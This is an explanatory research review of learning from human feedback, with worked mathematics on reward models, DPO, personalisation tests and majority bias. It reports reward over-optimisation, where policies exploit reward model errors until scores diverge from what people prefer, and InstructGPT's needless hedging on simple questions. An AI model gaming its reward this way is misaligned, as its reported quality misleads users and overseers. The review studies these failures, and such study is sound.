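# Does learning from human feedback give personalised, controllable and interpretable text generation?

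## What is learning from human feedback, and what do the three aims mean?

A language model is a program that gives a probability to each possible next token (roughly a word or part of one) and writes by picking one token at a time according to those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict very large amounts of text, mostly from the internet. This makes it good at continuing a document, but not necessarily at answering a question well. Learning from human feedback is a later stage of training in which people judge the model's outputs and developers use the judgements to change what it writes. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

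The method was used on simulated robots and Atari games before it was used on text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a robot or game and asked which was better. They chose comparisons over scores because people found them easier to give in some of the tasks. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to language models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) then used it for summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended it to many kinds of instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Besides comparisons, *Bridging the Gap*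 (2023), a survey of the work up to that point, lists star ratings, written comments and corrections to the text itself, and concludes that researchers had made too little use of most of them.

Besides better answers in general, people now hope this training will produce text that is personalised (it suits the reader), controllable (it follows the settings the reader chooses) and interpretable (someone can explain it). Whether the training can achieve these aims depends on how it uses people's judgements.

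### One judgement, from the person to the model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical review of current practice, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged the responses of 21 language models. The prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The person judging them preferred the second answer. The prompt, the two responses and the choice together make a *preference pair*. The pair doesn't record the reason for the choice, which may have been the correct name, the caution or just the fuller sentence.

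Developers need many thousands of these comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons. The roughly 33,000 prompts for this step came partly from the contractors and partly from OpenAI's customers, so the person who judged a response was often not the person who had asked for it.

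The next step turns the pairs into a *reward model*, which gives any response a score. Developers usually take a language model, remove its last layer, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. To connect scores with choices they use the *Bradley–Terry model*, a rule from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

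Equal scores mean an even chance either way, and the chance approaches certainty as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts who wins. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

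where $y_w$ is the response the person preferred, $y_l$ the other one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over all the pairs. Only differences enter. Add ten to the score of every response to a prompt and nothing changes, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Nor does $r(x,y)$ have any place for the identity of the judge. If developers fit it to everybody's pairs together, the result is a *shared reward model*, and that is the usual case.

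The standard check is *held-out accuracy*, which is the share of pairs kept out of training on which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.4% for labellers whose judgements were used in training and 69.6% for other labellers. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the training labellers agreed with one another.

Last, developers train the language model itself, now called the *policy*, to write responses that score well. The policy starts from a model that has already learned to imitate human-written answers; call its probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is

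$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy's probabilities from moving away from those of the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses the policy writes. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this objective as the typical one, and explains the need to stay close by saying that an unconstrained policy may exploit the reward model's errors. In practice, an algorithm such as proximal policy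 optimisation (PPO) makes many small updates to the policy. The reward model usually scores only the complete response, while the penalty is applied at each token.

Evidence supports the worry about errors. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model with progressively weaker penalties, then asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse even as the predicted score kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. A reward model can therefore predict existing choices well and still be a poor target for optimisation. Neither the accuracy figure nor a labeller's verdict establishes whether the text helps its eventual reader.

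The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by the exponential of the ratio of its reward to the penalty weight. Dividing by $Z(x)$ then makes the probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a real model, so developers train the model towards the solution instead of calculating it directly.

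### A case with one user

With one user and two possible answers, however, the arithmetic fits on a page. Suppose the user sees a short answer and a fuller answer to the same question on four occasions and picks the fuller one three times. The Bradley–Terry model fits best when $\sigma$ of the score gap equals 3/4, which gives a gap of $\log 3$, about 1.10. The loss bears this out. It averages 0.69 with no gap and 0.56 with a gap of 1.10, then climbs to 0.80 with a gap of 3, because the single contrary choice has become so improbable. (Had the user picked the fuller answer all four times, no finite gap would have been the best one, and the fitting would need a brake of some kind.)

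Now let the starting model write the fuller answer 20% of the time and the short one 80%, and set the short answer's reward at zero. With $\beta = 1$ the fuller answer gets a weight of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the short one 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the trained policy writes the fuller answer 0.6/1.4, or 43%, of the time. The objective at that point is 0.34. Leaving the model alone would have earned 0.22, and always writing the fuller answer would have earned −0.51, since the penalty would have swallowed the reward. Other penalty weights give other policies:

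| Penalty weight β | Factor on the fuller answer | Share of fuller answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 30% |
| 1 | 3 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | over 99.9% |

The user's taste is the same in every row. They wanted the short answer one time in four, but at a low penalty they will almost never see it. How often each answer appears depends on the user's taste, the starting model and the penalty the developer picked. The objective does not reward matching the user's three-to-one split.

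### Other uses of the same pairs

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, skips the separate reward model. It runs the exact solution backwards. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

and since the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

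$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each update makes the preferred response more probable and the other less probable, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. The policy doesn't need to generate text during training. In the one-user case with $\beta=1$, the DPO loss is lowest at the same 43%. With real networks and finite data, the two routes can give different results, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on how much data there is, how flexible the model is, and how badly the Bradley–Terry assumption fits. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue.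 DPO still assumes that one score per response accounts for every choice.

*Best-of-N sampling* keeps the reward model but does not change the policy. The policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. In the one-user case, four responses include at least one fuller answer 59% of the time, and ten do 89% of the time. Only the order of the scores matters, so a slight preference produces the same output as a strong one. Because the policy stays the same, developers could in principle use a different user's reward model for each request, though they would have to generate N responses each time. Best-of-N is no safer than training when the reward model is faulty. *Bridging the Gap* reports that in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 experiments, picking the best of many samples over-optimised the reward model about as much as training against it did.

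### Three aims that could fail

*Personalised* text varies by user to match each user's preferences. The aim fails if two people who want different things get the same answer, or if they get different answers and each would have preferred the other's. A system that infers from a user's name that they enjoy football metaphors varies its outputs without matching them to what the user prefers. The shared reward model can distinguish users only by what their prompts reveal about them.

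Text generation is *controllable* if the output changes as asked when someone changes a stated setting. A user who asks for half the length should get roughly half the length, and shouldn't lose the advice about checking sources unless the cut required it. *Steerability* is how faithfully a model moves to a requested style, attribute or viewpoint, and a *side effect* is an unrequested change in one attribute when another is adjusted. Ouyang and colleagues called InstructGPT "easier to control" than its predecessor GPT-3, partly because labellers found that it more often obeyed explicit constraints such as a limit of two paragraphs. They also reported that it did worse when an instruction combined several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. The penalty weight $\beta$ is not a control in this sense, because the developer fixes it before training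 and it governs how far the policy moves along a learned ranking without changing the ranking itself.

A model can be controllable without being personalised, and vice versa. For example, it might follow every instruction exactly but have no information about the user, or it might predict a user's usual preferences perfectly but fail to follow a request for something different.

*Interpretable* means that a person can find out what the training rewarded and why the model produced a particular text. It helps to examine the dataset, the reward and the policy separately, because understanding one does not guarantee understanding the others.

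The dataset is the easiest part to inspect, because Stiennon and colleagues published their 64,832 comparisons. Readers can see what people chose but have to guess why.

A reward model is harder to interpret. Its score is a weighted sum of unlabelled internal quantities, 4,096 of them in a model such as LLaMA 7B. Stiennon and colleagues tested theirs by comparing its scores for original and edited summaries. When an edit swapped the roles of the people in the story, their larger reward model preferred the original 97.2% of the time. When a labeller's edit both improved and shortened a summary, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. So the training had rewarded length more than people wanted, which the score alone could not have shown.

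Even if the reward were perfectly readable, the policy would still need explaining. In the one-user case, the 43% depends as much on the starting model's 20% as on the user's taste. In a real example, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions that had one fairly clear answer. They suspected that their instructions had told labellers to reward humility, that labellers had therefore favoured hedged answers, and that the reward model had learned this preference. This explanation is sensible and runs from the dataset through the reward to the policy, but they did not trace the links.

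### What the method was for

The researchers who developed the standard method wanted to improve output on average, as judged by a chosen group of people. Stiennon and colleagues defined their task as producing summaries that were "as good as possible, according to our judgments", and hired labellers because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. Labellers in the 2019 project had drifted from the researchers' notion of quality, so this time the researchers trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed. Labellers ended up agreeing with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. This arrangement treats a labeller's disagreement as a mistake or a sign that the instructions need to be clearer. Christiano and colleagues had earlier treated variation in a similar way, assuming a 10% chance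 that a person answers at random, to allow for error. *Bridging the Gap* discusses variation between annotators among the pitfalls of feedback, with remedies such as clearer guidelines and estimates of each person's reliability, although it acknowledges that some of the variation is real difference of opinion. This approach was reasonable for improving average output, and it worked. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3 85% of the time.

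Stiennon and colleagues warned that researchers' labels should probably not be the standard for tasks where people disagree about the right behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that fitting the average labeller may be undesirable in such cases, and suggested models that can be conditioned on the preferences of particular groups. They could not identify these cases from their own data because, to save money, most comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor.

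In 2026, the source of the judgements has changed more than what developers do with them. Liu and colleagues describe AI models that stand in for human judges, and automatic checkers that supply the reward in mathematics and programming, where a program can verify the answer. No such checker exists for tone, style and helpfulness, so these still require preference data. Liu and colleagues note that the standard Bradley–Terry fit still assumes that all annotators share one underlying preference. A common refinement gives each annotator a reliability parameter. This lets one person follow the common ranking more loosely than another, but two people cannot hold opposite rankings as long as the parameter is positive. Liu and colleagues regard the choice of target as unsettled: developers might estimate the average person's preferences, a subgroup's, an individual's, or some compromise that holds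 up across all of them. The formula does not favour any of these targets, and it describes a single person's preferences if it is fitted only to that person's pairs, as in the worked case.

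## What evidence would show that the aims are met?

A personalised reward model, fitted to one person's preference pairs, may predict that person's choices no better than a shared reward model does. Even if it predicts them well, the policy trained on it may write text the person doesn't want. Claims of control or interpretability can also be wrong without it being obvious, so each aim needs a test that could show it hasn't been met.

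### Room for personalisation

Before judging a personalised reward model, it helps to know how well one could possibly do. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the *room for personalisation* and bounds it from two sides. The lower bound is the accuracy of a shared reward model on the user's choices. If everyone wants the same thing, the shared model already captures it and leaves little to gain. The upper bound is the user's consistency, which researchers can measure by showing the same pairs again some days later and counting how often the user makes the same choice.

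Suppose a shared reward model correctly predicts a user's choices 62% of the time, and the user repeats their own earlier choices 85% of the time. That leaves 23 percentage points of room for improvement. A personalised reward model that reaches 66% has gained 4 of those points, or about a sixth.

A model's accuracy can exceed the 85% self-agreement rate, though. Suppose the user picks their favourite from a pair with probability $q$, independently each time. They make the same choice twice with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, while a model that always names the favourite is right with probability $q$, which is never lower. If $q$ is the same for every pair, 85% self-agreement implies a $q$ of about 0.92. If the user is certain about 70% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest, the best possible accuracy is exactly 85%. Most users probably fall between the two cases, so the room for improvement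 in the example is between 23 and 30 points. A reward model whose accuracy matches the self-agreement rate may therefore still be able to improve.

Few studies have measured self-agreement. Dong and colleagues list it as unknown for the Reddit summaries they used, and as perfect in their two synthetic datasets, where software made the choices. They guess that people agree with themselves less than 90% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember facts about their users, had ten participants judge a total of 75 of their own pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. The participants preferred the same response in 51 pairs, or 68.0%. They repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones. Ten people can give only a rough figure, but using 68% instead of 85% in the example reduces the room for improvement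 from 23 points to 6, so the same 4-point gain covers most of it.

### The shared model and the stranger

The personalised reward model has to beat a shared reward model trained on the same data. Otherwise, a gain from training on new data could be mistaken for a gain from personalisation. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) fitted a ready-made reward model to 200 users from Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries. The fitted model had one part common to all users and a separate part for each, and it was 3 points more accurate than the ready-made model. Setting every individual part to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so the gain came from learning what these users liked in common.

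The same comparison can expose faulty data. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code for LoRe, an earlier personalisation method, stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A reward model could therefore identify the preferred response by its punctuation. Held-out accuracy was about 98% with the fault and about 59% without it. A shared reward model trained on the same files would presumably also have scored close to 98%, strongly suggesting that the high accuracy had nothing to do with individual taste.

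A second comparison tests whether it matters whose preferences a reward was fitted to. Researchers fit a reward to each person, then score that person's held-out pairs twice, once with their own reward and once with the reward of another user picked at random. This test can disagree with the first, and a personalised model must do better in both to show that it has learned something individual that is also worth using. Suppose a user's own reward scores 58%, another user's 53% and the shared model 62%. The user's reward has captured something individual, but the shared model would still serve them better. If the scores are instead 64%, 64% and 62%, the personalised design has helped, perhaps because it has more parameters, but it makes no difference whose preferences were used.

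Eldagla and colleagues found an own-user advantage of about zero on PRISM and Community Alignment. This could mean that the data hold no individual signal or that the method is too weak to find one, so they also tested the method on 60 invented users with planted tastes, who made opposite choices on 37% of the response pairs. Among these users, a user's own reward beat a stranger's by 40 points. They then planted a preference in PRISM's real data, with 15 pairs per user, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore have found a strong preference of the planted kind, but it could still have missed weaker preferences or ones that the reward model represents differently.

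Both comparisons should hold for people and topics that were not in the training data. For a new user, the fair baseline is the shared model without personalisation. Eldagla and colleagues made this comparison with 5, 10, 25 and 50 pairs from each new user, and Dong and colleagues with 30, 100 and 300. The lower numbers are more realistic, since PRISM has only about 22 pairs per user. For new topics, researchers need to hold out whole topics. If they split the data at random, the same response can appear in both training and test, and the model may have memorised that it was preferred. Even a split by prompt is a weak test of whether a preference carries over to new topics, since someone who likes bullet points in a recipe may not want them in advice about a bereavement.

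### How many judgements are enough

If a model is right with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

In the PRISM split that Eldagla and colleagues used, the median user has 15 held-out pairs, so a single pair changes that user's score by almost 7 points. At 62% accuracy, the standard error is about 13 points, and a 95% interval extends roughly 25 points either way. A 4-point gain for one such user is too small to detect. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take nearly 600 held-out pairs from that user alone.

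Pooling makes a 4-point average gain much easier to detect. The split has 15,754 held-out pairs from 1,029 users, which would give a standard error of about 0.4 points if the pairs were independent. They are not, because each user contributes many pairs and some come from the same conversation. If results within a user correlate at 0.1, the standard error grows by about half, to 0.6 points, which is still small compared with a 4-point gain.

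But the pooled figure cannot show which users benefit. Suppose the model's true accuracy were 62% for every one of the 1,029 users, with 15 pairs each. It would still get 13 or more pairs right for about 39 users by chance. A researcher who picked out those users afterwards could mistake chance for evidence that personalisation works especially well for them. Claims about particular users or small minorities need more pairs from those people.

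### The text itself

Good held-out accuracy doesn't guarantee good new text, as Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimised summaries showed. Similarly, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* that personalised methods whose accuracy differed by 20 points produced text of almost the same quality. They measured quality by comparing generated titles for research papers with the titles the researchers had written. This avoids using a reward model to judge text it helped generate, but it is still an indirect measure, since a researcher might prefer the generated title to their own.

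The direct test is to ask the users, and *PRISM-X* (2026) is a good example. It brought back 530 PRISM participants, whose earlier preferences were on file, and had each evaluate four models: the base model, one trained on everyone's pooled preferences, one trained with weights for the individual, and one personalised by prompting. Participants ranked and rated the models by preference. They also judged separately how likely it was that each model knew their preferences and was personalised to them. These questions should be separate because a reply can contain many personal details and still be worse.

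Beating a baseline is not enough to show that text is personalised. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants chose the "personalised" assistant's response over a standard one in 62% of comparisons, although the assistant had learned from synthetic personas and the participants knew nothing about them. The paper takes this as a sign that people could detect personalisation, but a simpler explanation is that the responses were better for people in general. The user swap would help here too, by having people compare text written for them with text the same system wrote for somebody else, without telling them which is which.

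Researchers also need to account for length and layout, because in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, extra headings and extra length most strongly predicted a preference for the personalised response. An immediate preference doesn't show that the response benefited the person. To show that, researchers would have to follow people for longer and find out whether they finished the task, understood the answer or came to regret relying on it. They would also have to test safety and reasoning before and after personalisation to check whether it makes either worse.

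### Language models in place of users

Asking users to rate responses is slow and expensive, so many studies use a language model instead. *P-GenRM* (2026) evaluated a policy trained with a personalised reward model by having three language models rate, from 1 to 5, how well each new response suited a user, given that user's past preferences. Such ratings are only as reliable as the models' predictions of what the user would prefer.

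An early test of language models as judges of personalisation gave discouraging results. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave four models a description of a real person and asked which of two responses that person had chosen, where guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4, the best of them on average, was right 72.8% of the time on PRISM, 63.5% on opinion surveys and 59.1% on reactions to distressing news articles. It reached 94.6% on a set of Reddit posts, but there one of the two responses more or less stated the trait in the description. The researchers attributed much of the poor accuracy to thin descriptions, since knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, reveals little about what they like to drink. Asking the models how certain they were helped. GPT-4 was right on 90.8% of the PRISM pairs where it reported high certainty, but those were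 only 120 of 991 pairs, so most of the data still lacked a reliable judge.

All four models in the study are now long out of date, but one finding still holds. People who read the descriptions did about as well as GPT-4 at guessing what a stranger wants. On 300 survey questions, the majority of three readers was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time.

This weakens a common way of validating judges. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild* (2026) reports that its judge agreed 90% of the time with the majority among nine graduate students. In both studies, the humans applied someone else's criteria or profile. High agreement shows that the judge reads a profile as other people do, but both the judge and those people could be wrong about the user.

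When researchers compare newer judges with the users themselves, the picture is much worse. The 87 participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* supplied their own past queries and personal details, then compared a response that drew on those details with one that didn't. On the 291 pairs where they had a strong preference, GPT-5.2 predicted it 58.1% of the time with the details in view. Always betting against the personalised response would have scored 55.0%. An off-the-shelf reward model managed 52.9% with the same information. (The study had selected pairs in which the personal details made a large difference, so the figures may not carry over to everyday requests.)

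The errors favour personalisation, which is more troubling than their number. Users chose the personalised response in 45% of these pairs, GPT-5.2 in 67% and the reward model in 81%. Anyone relying on either model would have concluded that personalisation was clearly better, when users on balance preferred responses without it. Adding more test cases can't correct this bias.

Examples of a person's own past judgements might serve better than a profile. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who could pick either response or "neutral", and gave language models up to eight of a person's judgements to imitate. The target person's own examples beat other people's by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the models did pick up something individual, but the simulations did not reliably beat always giving the person's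 most frequent answer. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the simulations matched the annotator about 36% of the time, while random guessing among the three options would match 33%. This is weaker evidence of an individual signal than He and colleagues suggest, because they compare it with predicting the majority's answer, which would always fail in these cases. People who often departed from the consensus were the hardest to simulate, and they stand to gain most from personalisation. Newer, stronger language models than those in the study may do better. He and colleagues also note that they did not retest their annotators, so nobody knows how much better is possible.

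Simulated users are still useful when researchers set their tastes in advance, as with the 60 planted users above. A method that can't recover planted tastes is unlikely to recover real ones. Before using a judge to support claims about real people, researchers should check that it predicts those people's own choices on the same kind of text, and that its mistakes do not favour the system under test.

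### Control

Tests of control are simpler in one respect, because the user has stated what they want. Researchers measure how closely the output matches the request, then check for side effects. The policy's word choice is partly random, so tone varies a little even when the same request is repeated. Researchers therefore need to run the unchanged request several times to measure this variation, and count only the changes that exceed it.

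Testing a single setting can make a model look more controllable than it is. If short texts in the training data are mostly simple, a model may satisfy "short" and "simple" together by imitating familiar texts. A request for a short, highly technical text tests whether it can control length and complexity separately. InstructGPT had this kind of trouble with requests for films that were both from the 1930s and set in France. A fair test should include rare combinations and extreme values, and report those results separately, because an average over common requests would hide them.

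A program can count words, but a human reader or a language model has to judge warmth or formality. If a language model is the judge, its ratings need to be checked against people's ratings, just as they do when it judges preferences.

### Explanations

A good explanation of people's choices should predict choices that were not used to develop it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model read the choices of some participants and proposed readable features that might explain them, such as the number of headings or whether a response made unjustified assumptions about the user. The researchers fitted a weight to each of 12 such features. The weighted features correctly predicted 72.8% of other participants' strong preferences, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the response without personal details.

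Predicting people's choices doesn't show why they made them, however. Headings had the largest weight, but perhaps only because better-organised answers had more of them. To find out, researchers can add or remove headings without changing the words and ask people to choose again. If the choices stay the same, headings were only a marker for something else. The same experiment works on a reward model or a policy, but researchers have to run it on whichever one they want to explain. For example, Stiennon and colleagues edited summaries and checked how the reward model's score changed.

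The explanation should also hold when the method or data changes. Eldagla and colleagues looked for ideas such as "repetition" inside a reward model. They had a language model write pairs of texts, one with more of the quality and one with less, and took the average difference between the reward model's internal activations as the direction for that idea. They then repeated this with a second language model and identical prompts. The two "repetition" directions had a cosine of −0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. So a reward model that seemed to penalise repetition by one measure could seem to favour it by the other. Each direction had looked reliable when they split its own examples in half, and more examples from the same source would not have revealed the problem. They also flipped the preference labels at random and fitted the reward again, because an equally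 clear explanation from scrambled labels would have discredited the original. Accuracy fell to chance and none of the named ideas stood out.

### Credit where it is due

A system may pass all these tests for reasons unrelated to human feedback. The simplest alternative to training on feedback is to prompt the same language model with a description of the user, or a few of the user's past choices, and ask it to write accordingly. Rezk and colleagues found that, with models of 7 billion parameters, retrieved examples in the prompt beat the best personalised reward method at matching the titles users had written. Researchers who leave out this comparison can credit training with a gain that a prompt would also have produced. Tests of control need the same comparison, using a prompt that asks for the style.

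Another possible explanation is that preference training improves the text even when no person supplied the preferences. *GRAVITY* (2025) used synthetic preferences derived from user profiles to train a model to write book descriptions, and 120 participants in four countries preferred its versions to the baselines and to the original descriptions. *FSPO* (2025) also trained on synthetic preferences before testing on real people. If AI-generated pairs work as well as human ones, the gains come from preference training and may not depend on human judgements. To separate these explanations, a study would need to compare versions of one base model that differ only in what they receive: a prompt with the user's profile, AI-generated pairs, pooled human pairs, or the user's own pairs. The same users would then judge all of them blind.

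The table below collects the tests. A single failure is enough to sink the specific claim in its row, though not the others.

| Aim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation: prediction | Compare with a shared reward model trained on the same data, and report the gain as a share of the room for personalisation | No gain, or a gain within the sampling error |
| Personalisation: individual fit | Score each user's held-out pairs with their own reward and with another user's | The other user's reward does as well |
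| Personalisation: reach | Repeat both comparisons on new users and whole new topics | A new user does as well with the shared model, or the gain disappears on new topics |
| Personalisation: text | Users blindly compare text written for them with the shared model's text and with text written for someone else | They prefer the shared model's text, or like the other person's text equally |
| Control: accuracy | Measure the distance between the requested and actual level of an attribute | The output barely moves, or stops far from the target |
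| Control: side effects | Measure other attributes against their ordinary variation | They shift by more than repeated runs of the unchanged request do |
| Control: combinations | Request rare combinations and extreme values | The model meets each request alone but not together |
| Interpretability: prediction | Use the explanation to predict choices or scores that its author has not seen | It does no better than a simple guess |
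| Interpretability: cause | Change only the named factor | The choice, score or text stays the same |
| Interpretability: stability | Repeat with another method, another sample and scrambled labels | The explanation changes, or scrambled labels give one just as good |
| Credit to human feedback | Compare with a profile in the prompt and with AI-generated pairs, using the same base model | Either does as well |

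## What does one shared reward model learn when users disagree?

When users want different things, fitting a shared reward model resolves their disagreement by a rule that developers rarely choose. The rule comes from the Bradley–Terry fit, and a small example shows most of its effects.

### Two groups and two answers

Suppose many people ask how a mortgage works, and the policy can give two answers. Answer A is compact and technical, and answer B is longer and in plain words. The *utility* of an answer is how much it is worth to a user, from 0 to 1. For 70% of users, A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.5. The other 30% cannot follow A, so A is worth 0 to them and B is worth 1. The average utility across all users is 0.56 for A and 0.65 for B.

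Developers see choices and not utilities. Let each user follow the Bradley–Terry rule with their own utilities $u$:

$$P(\text{user prefers A}) = \sigma\big(s\,(u(A)-u(B))\big).$$

Here $s$ is the *choice sharpness*, which sets how reliably choices follow utilities and is separate from the KL weight $\beta$. With $s = 5$, a majority user picks A 82% of the time and a minority user picks it 0.7% of the time. In the pooled data, users pick A in about 57% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.818 + 0.3 × 0.007). The best-fitting reward model therefore scores A above B by $\log(0.574/0.426)$, or about 0.30, although B has the higher average utility.

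This reward model predicts A every time. Its held-out accuracy is 57% overall, but 82% for the majority and under 1% for the minority. A separate reward model for each group would reach 87%.

Training the policy makes the imbalance worse. If the starting model writes each answer half the time and the KL weight is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{0.30/0.1}$, or about 20. The trained policy then writes A about 95% of the time, even for people who get nothing from it.

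A wins because the pooled comparisons underweight strong preferences. The minority's preference is more than three times as strong as the majority's (a utility difference of 1 against 0.3), but it moves a user's choices only about 1.6 times as far from an even split, because nobody can pick B more than 100% of the time. Less reliable users would have given a better result. If $s$ were below about 2.6, B would win the pooled comparisons, because when choices are noisy, how often someone picks an answer still reveals how much they care.

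The 57% could also have come from users who all agree. If every user valued A 0.06 more than B, the pooled comparisons would look the same, and A would be the right answer for everyone. One choice from each user is not enough to tell the two populations apart.

Calling A the wrong result in the divided population assumes that one person's utility can be added to another's. Someone who thinks each person should count equally, however strongly they feel, could accept A as a fair majority decision. But giving A to the minority is harder to defend when the system could have given them B.

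### How small majorities grow

With two responses, an even start and a pooled win rate of $p$ for A, the trained policy writes A and B in the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The policy reproduces the pooled split at $\beta = 1$. At 0.1 it raises the odds to the tenth power, which turns a 51% preference into 60% of the output and a 55% preference into 88%. At 0.01, a 51% preference becomes 98% of the output. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives this result and says that exponents of 10 or 100 are why RLHF vastly over-represents majority preferences. Training that favours one side so heavily may also make a policy harder to steer towards the other.

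The starting model also matters, as in the one-user case. If it writes A 99% of the time, a 57% preference for B leaves A at about 99% even at $\beta = 1$. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case, in which the minority's response almost disappears, *preference collapse*, and reports it in experiments with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

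Raising the KL weight until the output matches the pooled split would not personalise the text, because the policy would write A 57% of the time for every user. Whether users got the answer they need would depend on chance, and average utility would be about 0.60.

### A vote nobody called

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity, the day of the week or the labelling instructions. They prove a general rule that Bradley–Terry fitting over hidden context ranks responses by their *Borda count*, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to another response drawn from the pool.

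Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey, give a short proof. Suppose there are unlimited comparisons and each response can have any score. At the best fit, the win rate that the scores predict for each response, averaged over the pool, must equal the actual one:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big],$$

where $z$ is a response drawn from the pool. The right-hand side rises whenever $r(y)$ rises, so a higher score always goes with a higher Borda count.

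With only two answers, the Borda count picks the one that wins more comparisons, but adding a third answer can reverse their order. Let C be a plainly worded answer with little content, worth 0 to the majority and 0.5 to the minority. A beats C 71% of the time, and B beats C 92% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, B's Borda count is 0.67 and A's is 0.64. The fitted scores now put B ahead by about 0.10, although no one has changed their mind about A or B, and A still wins 57% of the direct comparisons between them. B gains because almost everyone prefers it to C, while the minority prefers C to A.

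Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower group. That helped in this case, but they also give the standard criticism that it can favour bland responses over ones that some people love and others dislike. The result also depends on which responses are in the pool. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, and the number of paraphrases can change the scores even though that number doesn't reflect what people want.

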